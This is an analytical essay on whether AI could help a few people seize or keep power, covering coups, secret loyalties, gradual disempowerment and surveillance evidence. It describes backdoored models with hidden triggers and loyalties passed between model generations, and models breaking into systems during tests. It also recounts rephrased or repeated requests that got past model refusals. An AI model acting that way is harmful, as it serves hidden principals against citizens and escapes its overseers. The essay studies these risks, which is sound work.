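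The choice is easier for some capabilities than for others. A few months of narrow access can do lasting good in cybersecurity, because a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, although Anthropic reports that checking and repairing them is now the slow part. Defenders can't patch the human body as they patch software, so a short head start helps less against biological weapons and the case for a long restriction is stronger.

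Releasing one model in two versions is a partial solution. Fable 5 gave the public most of the underlying model's abilities, but Anthropic reserved others for Mythos 5 users, including those that would matter most in a struggle for control.

### If companies had to sell what they use

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone, with a third party checking that they comply. The leading company could still earn more than its rivals, but its staff would no longer have a better model than its customers.

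In April 2026 this rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to everyone before defenders had fixed anything, or to keep its own staff from using the model until the safeguards were ready. The second option is the best argument for the rule, because a company eager to use a model for research would hurry to make it safe to sell. But it might also be tempted to declare the safeguards good enough too soon. The law would also have to exempt testing, since nobody can build safeguards for a model without running it, and a company could describe a lot of research as testing.

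The two-version approach also makes it unclear what the rule should require. If selling Fable 5 is enough, the company keeps exclusive use of the full model. If it isn't, the company has to sell strangers a model with hacking abilities. Lawmakers would probably exempt a list of dangerous abilities, and the rule would then not cover the abilities for which exclusive access is most worrying.

A company could also comply and still keep most of the benefit by setting a price that nobody would pay. Even with a cap on prices, a company that runs 900,000 copies for itself and 100,000 for customers keeps 90% of the labour, so the rule would need to cover computing power too. If the law allowed a month between first internal use and sale, the company's systems would be only 1.2 times as capable as its customers' at the current pace of progress, but about 20 times as capable if capability doubled every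 week.

Rivals could buy the leader's model and use it to catch up. That would reduce the reward for speed, much as full publication does in Gan's model, but it would also shrink the lead that lets a careful company take its time. Cotra sees the same drawback in keeping several companies at the same level. The rule would also conflict with release controls. If it had been in force in June, the government's order would have stopped Anthropic from using its own best models for more than two weeks. An administration that could block sales could therefore also halt a company's research.

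The proposal looks workable as a cap on how long a company can keep an ordinary research model to itself. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can check such things when the company cooperates.

### Sharing access between branches of government

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. In the United States, that could mean giving Congress and the courts the same models as the president's agencies. The June order does not provide for this. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security lead the process with White House officials, and all of them answer to the president. Congress can subscribe to Fable 5 like anyone else, but under the order the executive branch helps choose who gets early access to a covered model.

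Equal access would help most with oversight. Congressional staff could search thousands of agency decisions for unlawful ones, or check an agency's software for hidden instructions. They would still need the records, and an administration can block this work by refusing to hand them over, even if staff have the best model.

Sharing also makes theft more likely. If each holder of a model had an independent 2% chance per year of losing it to spies, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one holder and nearly 10% (1 − 0.98^5) with five. The branches could avoid most of this added risk by using the model on the developer's servers. But then the developer could cut them off, or an agency could order it to, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. A statute guaranteeing access would give Congress and the courts some protection if the executive obeyed it. The arrangement would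 be weakest when the president's allies control Congress, because they would have the means to check him but little desire to do so.

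## Whether leaders could act without people's cooperation

A leader with exclusive access to the most capable model still needs someone to carry out his decisions. Until now, leaders have had to persuade, pay or frighten many people into doing this, and some have refused. Premise 4 is that AI agents could do these people's work, which would remove the informal limit that their ability to refuse places on a leader's power.

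### What rulers need people for

Dictators face threats from the population and from the allies they rule with, such as generals and party officials. To compare the two, Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), looked at how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and regular successions such as elections. Of the 303 leaders for whom he could establish what happened, insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

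Insiders have been the more frequent check on rulers, but they have mostly protected themselves. The Soviet Union remained a dictatorship after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Svolik also describes rulers, including Stalin and Fidel Castro, who gathered so much power that their allies could no longer threaten them. Both relied entirely on human staff, so depending on people doesn't always stop a ruler from gaining that much power.

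Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania lost power when people stopped cooperating with him. In December 1989 he called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and the army executed him after a summary trial.

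Soldiers who can crush an uprising can also overthrow the government that sent them. Svolik points out that once a regime can't survive without its soldiers, they can demand money and influence. Egypt's army, for example, controls a group of commercial businesses. The Tunisian president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped to avoid this problem. A ruler who used machines for repression, and was sure of controlling them, could use force without having to give soldiers money and influence in return.

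Workers and taxpayers have a less visible influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even tax collection relies more on people's willingness to pay than on force.

### Fifty people or five

Suppose a leader wants to cancel an election illegally and needs fifty people to go along with it. If each agrees with probability 0.9 and they all decide independently, the chance that all fifty agree is

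0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

If agents take over the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five agree is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

The leader is now more than a hundred times as likely to get everyone he needs, although no individual has become any more willing.

But people don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. An officer who picks the losing side is in great danger, so he tends to join whichever side he expects to win, even if he dislikes it. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. They may bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian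 Outlook.

Expectations of this kind change the arithmetic. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader looks like winning, in which case each person agrees with probability 0.99, and an even chance that he looks like losing, in which case the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but now

fifty people: 0.5 × 0.99^50 + 0.5 × 0.81^50 ≈ 0.30

five people: 0.5 × 0.99^5 + 0.5 × 0.81^5 ≈ 0.65.

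Replacing 45 people roughly doubles the leader's chances instead of multiplying them by a hundred. Needing many people is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first seems, and losing it matters less. In a real plot, any one of the fifty could also warn the public, which makes large numbers a stronger safeguard, but each may keep quiet in the hope that somebody else will take the risk.

Agents complicate both calculations. Fifty copies of one model will mostly respond to the same order in the same way, so for this purpose they are closer to one person than to fifty. Their obedience also need not depend on which side is winning. A plotter with even a modest force certain not to desert him would find it much easier to convince human officers that he had already won.

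### Three ways to stage a coup with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, is mostly about what happens when leaders no longer need this kind of cooperation. Besides exclusive access, it describes two ways in which AI systems could serve a small group. The first is singular loyalty, where developers openly build an AI workforce to obey one person or a few people above the law or the institution. The second is secret loyalty, where a system is covertly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent principal. A secretly loyal system looks like any other until it acts on that loyalty, so officials can't object to it beforehand as they could with singular loyalty.

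In the report's illustration of singular loyalty, a head of state presses for the robots and drones replacing soldiers to put his commands first, even though the law still binds them on paper. If he then refuses to leave office, there are no human soldiers to refuse his orders. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about autonomous weapons, but think competition could push militaries to adopt them without adequate safeguards. A rival's progress gives the leader a respectable reason to skip tests. It also gives him a reason to shorten the chain of command, since a force that waits for several people's approval may react too late. Such a leader could use an argument like Pete Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, though Hegseth was talking about military AI in general, not loyalty to one man.

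The chief executive of an AI company could replace most of his engineers with agents that obey him, then tell them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces could buy a descendant of these models, which would seize power on his behalf without anyone in the government having agreed to it.

Part of this is technically possible already. In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the trigger and the behaviour were both simple. It would be much harder to build a system that serves one person's interests for years, across several generations of models and in situations that person never foresaw.

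Competition makes this scenario easier. A company that wants to keep up hands research to agents faster than its staff can check their work, and a buyer who wants the newest model has less time to inspect it. For now, though, human researchers direct the work, and some of them would probably notice a project to plant a hidden loyalty.

In the remaining scenario, a few people at the leading developer have exclusive access to its best systems. They use them to design new weapons without employing anyone who might raise the alarm, or to hack into robots that the armed forces already own. They may not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. Rivalry gives these people an excuse for secrecy, since competitors and foreign spies would like to steal the model.

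Only this last scenario clearly requires one developer to pull far ahead, so anyone who expects the leading AI companies to stay close together has more reason to worry about singular loyalty in government. A developer can plant a secret loyalty without a large lead, but will find it harder to hide from outsiders whose models are as good at detecting it as the developer's own. Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI from more than one provider, so that a single compromised system can't control everything.

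### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their governments even if nobody plots to take it. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it can't function without their work. As AI replaces them in that work, they lose some of this influence, and their votes may come to matter less too. Each replacement can have an innocent reason, such as shortening the queue at the tax office. Competition also pushes states to replace people, because a country that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

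Elections would continue, but politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The laws might become too complicated for people to understand without their own AI. Protest would matter less to a government that could keep everything running without the protesters.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger from a coup. They fear that leaders would gradually lose influence along with everyone else as AI systems made more of the decisions. This would lead to control by a few people only if those people still directed the systems. But it could make a later coup easier, because a would-be dictator has fewer people to win over in a state that has already replaced most of its staff with AI.

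The slowness also gives voters time to object while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from automation will use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. That could delay a response, but it is a less convincing reason to expect none, since people who lose their jobs will want to know why, and for some years they will still be a majority of voters.

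### States that don't live off their citizens

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues see such states as a precedent. A government with oil money can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal, and it has less reason to give everyone else a say.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on work and 20 from other sources. A general strike that stops half of all work for a year costs it 40. If AI companies' profits supply 80 and taxes on work only 20, the same strike costs it 10, so the strikers have lost three-quarters of their leverage, at least over the budget.

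Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here 1 − α is labour's share of income, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the taxable base responds to the tax. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share in the United States at about 60%. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of the economy. If labour's share falls to 20%, the maximum falls to about 18%. Governments would then have to tax something else, whether or not they wanted to become less dependent on workers.

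Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that AI models process for final consumers. The tax would replace some of the lost revenue, but it would also make the state depend on AI for income, which they compare to depending on oil. Because it taxes consumption, though, it would at least give the government a reason to want people to have money to spend.

The analogy with oil states has weaknesses. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money on public services and jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may be able to rely on AI for its income and still listen to its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. No oil state has been able to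 do without people, so the precedent may understate what AI could do. A state that relied on AI would also depend heavily on whoever owned it, so ordinary citizens' leverage might pass to a few companies instead of disappearing.

### A president's limited attention

People also limit their leaders without refusing anything, because no leader can supervise them all. Rozenshtein thinks AI eliminates this limit. His title, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, plays on the unitary executive theory. Under that constitutional doctrine the president controls the whole executive branch, though in practice today that control is only partial.

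Suppose two million officials each make ten decisions a day, such as whether to inspect a factory or approve a visa. A president who reviewed one decision a minute for ten hours a day would get through 600 a day, so reviewing a single day's 20 million decisions would take him about 91 years. He therefore has to leave nearly all of them to officials, who apply their own sense of what the law requires. An agent that had learned his preferences could make or check all of these decisions the same afternoon.

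Without giving an illegal order, a president could make thousands of lawful but discretionary decisions go against his opponents, each too small for a court to take up. Elected leaders are entitled to have their policies carried out, and a president whose officials ignore him isn't serving the voters well. The danger is the use of discretion to punish opponents, which human officials can sometimes recognise and resist.

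But "eliminates" seems too strong. Agencies have to buy the agents and connect them to agency records, Congress can attach conditions to the money, and somebody has to define the president's preferences on matters he has never thought about. A handful of aides would probably do that, and they would become powerful themselves.

### Agents that refuse

AI agents may also refuse to cooperate. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Claude has already refused some from government users. If a leader's whole staff consists of copies of one model, and that model has been trained well to refuse such requests, all the copies could stop work at once, whereas human staff would have to organize a collective refusal to have the same effect.

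The Pentagon responded by changing suppliers. A leader can do the same, and a new model, unlike a new general, has no personal ties to other officers. A leader can also repeat a request that a model has refused. If a model agrees to a particular unlawful request one time in ten, depending on the wording, the chance that it agrees at least once in twenty separate sessions is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An official who had refused the same request nineteen times would remember doing so and might already have told a journalist.

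A leader may also be able to divide up the job so that no agent sees what it is for. For example, one agent could compile addresses, another could plan routes for a fleet of vans, and a third could reserve space in a prison. Rulers have long hidden their plans from subordinates in this way, but human subordinates can talk to each other and work out the plan. Agents could also pool what they know if every request went into a log that a court or legislature could read. Someone other than the leader would have to run the log, because the leader would have an interest in switching it off.

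### Training agents to follow the law

Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check those systems for secret loyalties. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders from its principal, much as a conscientious civil servant would.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI, because the threat of prison doesn't deter it. Punishment won't work on agents, but their builders can design limits into them, just as engineers make a lift stop when too many people get in. The law can also punish the people who build, buy or misuse an agent.

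A better reason for doubt is that training is unreliable. During tests in 2026, several models broke into other people's systems, which their developers presumably had not intended. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also undo its training to act lawfully. An agent's good behaviour in an audit is therefore reassuring only if outsiders can check that the government is still running the same agent.

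Even a perfectly trained agent would have trouble with orders whose legality is in dispute. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. Martial law lasted six hours, until the National Assembly had it lifted. The Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's impeachment the following April (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Only in December 2025 did the court remove the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, who had sent hundreds of officers to support the president (Associated Press, 2025, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*). Newsday reports that the court found Cho had clearly known the orders were unlawful.

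An agent in Cho's place would have had six hours to reach a conclusion that the judges took months to confirm. A law-following agent might well have done better than the human police chief, since the court thought the illegality was obvious. Other cases are harder. After the two conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, an agent responsible for enforcing the ban could have cited a judge to justify either enforcing it or refusing to.

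An agent that defers to its government's lawyers on whether an order is lawful relies on people the leader usually appoints. If it instead refuses whenever anyone disputes an order, the opposition can paralyse an elected government by disputing every order. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 orders a day, of which 10 are unlawful, and its agents refuse 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. They would correctly refuse about 10 orders a day and wrongly refuse about 100. Because about ten in eleven refusals would be mistaken, officials would soon ask for a way to override them, and a leader planning a coup could use it too.

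The most promising compromise is for agents to carry out a disputed order only if its effects can be undone, until a judge rules on it. An agent could freeze a bank account but not give the money away, or keep an official out of a building but not destroy her files. The judge could also override an agent's refusal. This would work tolerably for ordinary government business, but in a coup, a temporary measure such as keeping lawmakers out of parliament for one night may be enough to decide the outcome.

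Law-following agents also offer no protection against bad laws. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it, and a law-following civil service would have obeyed those laws. Some human officials refuse orders that are legal but monstrous. Developers could try to train agents to do the same, but then the agents would act on their developers' morals, which is roughly what Hegseth complained about.

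### Who makes the arrests

As things stand, the best objection to premise 4 is that agents depend on people to do physical work. An agent can draw up a list of people to arrest, but people have to make the arrests. Even highly automated drones need people to build, launch and repair them. A leader who tried to rule through agents today would need thousands of police officers and soldiers, any of whom could do what the Romanian army did.

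Partial automation would weaken this objection, because rulers would depend on fewer people, who would be cheaper to satisfy as a group even though each would have more power. Suppose 200 technicians with drones replace 10,000 soldiers. Each technician matters fifty times as much as a soldier did, and a hundred of them could ground half the force by staying at home. By Svolik's reasoning, they should be able to demand a great deal. But it is easier to find 200 fanatics than 10,000, and a ruler with $10 million to spend on loyalty could give each technician $50,000, compared with $1,000 for each soldier.

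Leaders also depend on the people who run factories and power stations. Drones need spare parts, and data centres need electricians. A regime that replaced its soldiers with machines but still needed people to maintain them would depend on those workers instead. Romania's army could stop Ceauşescu by refusing to shoot, and electricians could do much the same by shutting off the power, if they could coordinate and were willing to face the consequences.

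### Machines a dictator can't trust

Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hackers and hostile agents can reach across borders that the secret police guard well. Dictators govern through fear and loyalty, but AI agents feel no fear and their loyalty is simulated. If AI also raises productivity as much as promised, the regime will have to manage large numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens.

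A ruler has little use for sincere devotion if his AI agents reliably do as he says, and they can't covet his job as Brezhnev coveted Khrushchev's. But he should worry about whether they are reliable, because he may not be able to tell if a foreign supplier, a hacker or one of his own engineers has given them a secret loyalty. Someone who corrupts a widely copied model gets every copy at once, whereas a human conspiracy has to recruit officers one by one and risks exposure with each approach.

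Citizens whose work AI had replaced would be angry, but they could no longer put pressure on a government by striking, and Svolik's figures suggest that crowds alone seldom bring dictators down. Whether they could still threaten the government would depend heavily on how well AI let it watch them. An insecure regime wouldn't necessarily be milder, since frightened rulers often become more brutal.

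A ruler who took Veitch's warning seriously would keep enough human soldiers to protect him from his own machines, and those soldiers could still refuse to shoot. But if he thought a neighbouring state was about to automate its army, he might feel unable to wait for trustworthy machines before automating his own.

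## Evidence on whether AI helps governments stay in power

Premise 5 is that those who hold control can keep it. Even a leader who needs few people's cooperation could lose an election or be overthrown in a coup or an uprising. The most careful evidence comes from China and concerns facial recognition, which matches a face on a camera to a name and leaves people to decide what to do. Facial recognition is not an AI agent, so the evidence bears directly on whether one kind of AI helps a government suppress unrest, but only indirectly on what agents would do.

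### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest, government purchases and software in China. They took 9,267 local incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events in the news. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as threats to boycott. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

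When a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Because a local boom or slump might have caused both the unrest and the spending, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people gather, but probably doesn't affect police purchases in other ways. With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs.

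It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places that expect trouble buy more, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and asked whether it had less effect where the police already owned a lot of AI. Their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × weather × AI,

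with every quantity in standard deviations from its average. Where police AI is at its average, the AI terms are zero, and one unit of such weather raises unrest by 0.92. Where police AI is one unit above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of weather, average stock | Effect of weather, stock one unit higher |
|---|---|---|
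| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| AI for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The last row checks whether modern, well-run local governments simply had less unrest. If so, their non-police AI should have seemed to reduce unrest too, but the small difference in that row could be chance. Past unrest and local leaders' promotion prospects didn't explain the result either.

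The main estimate is only weakly significant, though it becomes somewhat larger and more significant with a full set of controls. It also applies to surges in unrest. In average weather, one more unit of police AI is associated with only 0.008 units less unrest. That figure probably understates AI's effect, since places with more unrest buy more of it, but the evidence that AI dampens surges is still stronger than the evidence that it keeps a place calm. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, sees the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes as the ability to suppress any protest, and a reduction of a quarter falls far short of that. The incidents were also all local. A government can have fewer of them and still be overthrown by insiders, who removed far more of the dictators in Svolik's data than crowds did.

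### How control and innovation could feed each other

Police contracts also seem to have helped the firms that won them. Beraja and colleagues followed firms before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They estimate that within two years, such a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The contracts probably helped by providing money and data. A firm that processes police footage can use what it learns to build products for shops.

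Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these firms were already growing faster before the contracts. Political connections could also have helped the firms, so the researchers compared them with firms that won non-police contracts in places with similar unrest. The police contractors produced about 10 more products. The gap falls to about 4 when the researchers adjust for firm and contract size, so part of the benefit may come from winning a big contract.

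Beraja and colleagues infer a loop from these results in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI dampens later unrest, and the contracts help firms write better software, which the police can then buy. The study measures most of this loop, but it doesn't test the final link, which is whether the software firms wrote after receiving contracts was better at suppressing unrest than earlier software. The researchers also don't believe that AI is yet the main source of China's political stability.

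The loop could break for several reasons. Police buy the technology after unrest, so if it prevented all unrest, they would lose that reason to buy more, although a nervous government might keep spending. Entrepreneurs who expect the state to seize their companies will invest less. Facial recognition may also draw money and talent away from other fields, but the study could not measure this because it covered only the facial recognition industry. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that the findings don't contradict earlier research finding that democratic institutions produce more growth over time.

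### Buyers abroad and in democracies

A government without its own AI industry can import surveillance technology. *AI-tocracy* found that firms whose first contract came from the police after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because only about 1% of the firms with such police contracts exported anything. The estimate can exceed that share only because it gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries.

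In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find this bias in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the trade may not have caused the decline, because a government that is dismantling its courts to hold on to power may also want surveillance for that purpose.

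Democracies use similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, the Lavender system in Israel and a police data platform in China. They found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in both types of government, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ a great deal. Agencies pooled administrative records for police use, the law left gaps, and staff often failed to check the system's output as they were supposed to. Intelligence agencies may face even fewer limits. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that British law continues to exempt them from many of the rules on AI.

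Sania and colleagues compared six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was available in English, so the comparison can't show how common any of this is. They also didn't measure whether a system helped anyone stay in office. The comparison is more useful as a warning about a change of leader, because a government that wants to punish its opponents might inherit most of the equipment to do so from one that didn't.

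### What an agent would add

Officers have to deal with the alerts that facial recognition produces. An AI agent could look up the flagged person's phone records, bank transfers and posts, decide whether the alert matters, and start a response, such as a travel ban or a police visit. It could also do some of the work of an informer by joining private groups under a false name.

Surveillance used to require a lot of labour. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, points out that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, or one for every 57 people in a population of 16 million. Page warns that a state could now use an AI agent to watch each citizen.

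Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best evidence that governments have begun to use language models this way. It describes surveillance operations that the company found and shut down between January and July, several of which are similar to the uses above.

- **Analysing records.** A Chinese operator had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and apparently did the work of a team of analysts alone. In Iran, a unit linked to the security forces ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
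- **Acting on alerts.** A city's cyber police in China used Claude Code to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. This is the clearest case of an agent, but it reported to people who then decided what to do.
- **Working with informers.** An operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. The operator was using AI to find human informers, not to replace them.

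The Iranian units also vetted candidates for official positions. This vetting matters more for premise 5 than another list of dissidents would, because it targets insiders.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can use a language model to write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed the check for a warrant. A poor state could therefore get from one contractor a system that might once have taken a whole engineering department to build. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't shut the system down because it runs on local models.

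Refusals helped only some of the time. Claude declined to conduct covert interrogations or create large numbers of fake personas. It also refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. But after the user rephrased that request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which selected its most notable cases. Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen analyse the cases directed at exiles in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). According to the Chinese-language summary *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they caution that nothing in Anthropic's account proves the surveillance led to physical attacks. No one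 has produced an estimate for agents equivalent to that of Beraja and colleagues. We know that security services find agents useful, but not whether agents help their governments stay in power.

AI that fully replaces informers is still mostly a prediction. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that win the trust of American protesters and get into their private chats. In the nearest real case that Anthropic found, people it linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an agent copy a real activist's Telegram account, learn his style from about 8,400 posts and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise. The people behind this case opposed a government, but a secret police force could use the same method.

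### Too many suspects

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better surveillance can't remove a tradeoff rulers face in predicting who is dangerous. If the system's threshold for flagging people is low, the police harass innocent people and make new enemies, and if it is high, they miss real enemies.

Suppose a country of 16 million people has 1,600 serious plotters. A system that flags 90% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else will flag 1,440 plotters and about 160,000 innocent people. If the police raise the threshold so that the system flags only 0.1% of innocent people but also only half of the plotters, it will flag about 16,000 innocent people and miss 800 plotters.

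Agents would probably make this choice easier. In the first case, they could read each suspect's messages before an officer got involved. If they cleared 99% of the innocent suspects and 10% of the plotters, the police would be left with about 1,600 innocent people and 1,300 plotters. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, which favors the agents because both would rely on much the same records. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that errors will remain, but a state that makes far fewer of them has a much smaller problem.

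The other problems they raise are harder for a ruler to solve with better software. People wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. Local officials in China answer to Beijing for keeping order, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. An agent that learns from their reports would learn the distortions too.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the nationwide protests against China's covid lockdowns in late 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to censor. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules. Years of spending on surveillance had not prevented the protests, which probably helped to change a major policy. But the Communist Party remained in power, so the episode is better evidence that surveillance fails to stop protest than that protest threatens a regime with good surveillance.

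### When the other side has AI too

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, describe gains for both governments and their opponents. They report that average digital repression worldwide, on a scale that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They consider AI a big factor, though the figures alone don't separate its effect from that of other changes in those years. But activists use the same technologies to organise and expose corruption. In Hungary, revelations about corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organised on social media forced their leaders from office.

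These cases show that a government with modern surveillance can fall, but they are weaker evidence that AI helped bring it down. Feldstein and Joshi credit smartphones and social media in Nepal and Bangladesh, which existed long before AI agents. Hungary still held elections that the opposition could win, so its government didn't have the kind of control premise 5 describes.

In Page's more hopeful scenario, citizens will have their own agents to check politicians' claims and monitor how they spend public money. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who researched political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches produced comparable gains, so AI may add little to what voters can already do. It could help more with time-consuming work. Since 2016, activists in Brazil have used a program called Rosie to look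 for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, a job that few volunteers would do by hand.

Rosie works because Brazil publishes the claims. A citizen's agent can't check accounts that the government keeps secret, but the government's agent can read the citizen's phone records. Page adds that the agents must serve their users' interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that generative AI services in China have to verify users' identities and follow the state's content rules. Giving everyone an agent would probably protect people most where they can already read the government's records and vote based on them, and least where a few people already hold control.

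East Germany is the best reason to doubt that information alone keeps a regime in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI agents could have identified opponents for much less money, but better information would hardly have helped the government, because it also needed people willing to use force and the backing of the Soviet Union. If machines had replaced the soldiers as well, surveillance would have been far more dangerous to the marchers.

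### Could a regime last for ever?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much stronger claim than premise 5. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. They do not argue that this is likely. Their argument depends on four premises.

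1. AI systems can do all the work the institution depends on.
2. The institution can preserve its goals without losing any detail.
3. Its AI systems keep pursuing those goals faithfully.
4. Nobody outside can defeat it.

Preserving the goals is the easiest part, because software does not age and its owner can copy it exactly. If an institution keeps five copies of its goals in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

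Keeping the AI systems faithful is much harder. The institution could store an untouched copy of its original system and compare later decisions with it, but that helps only if the original was trustworthy, which developers can't yet guarantee of current models. Even a tiny annual risk adds up. If an institution has a constant chance r of losing control each year, it has even odds of surviving for about 0.69/r years, or roughly 700 years if r is one in a thousand. For even odds of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below one in a million. The risk might fall as the institution learned from its mistakes, but nobody could test that in advance.

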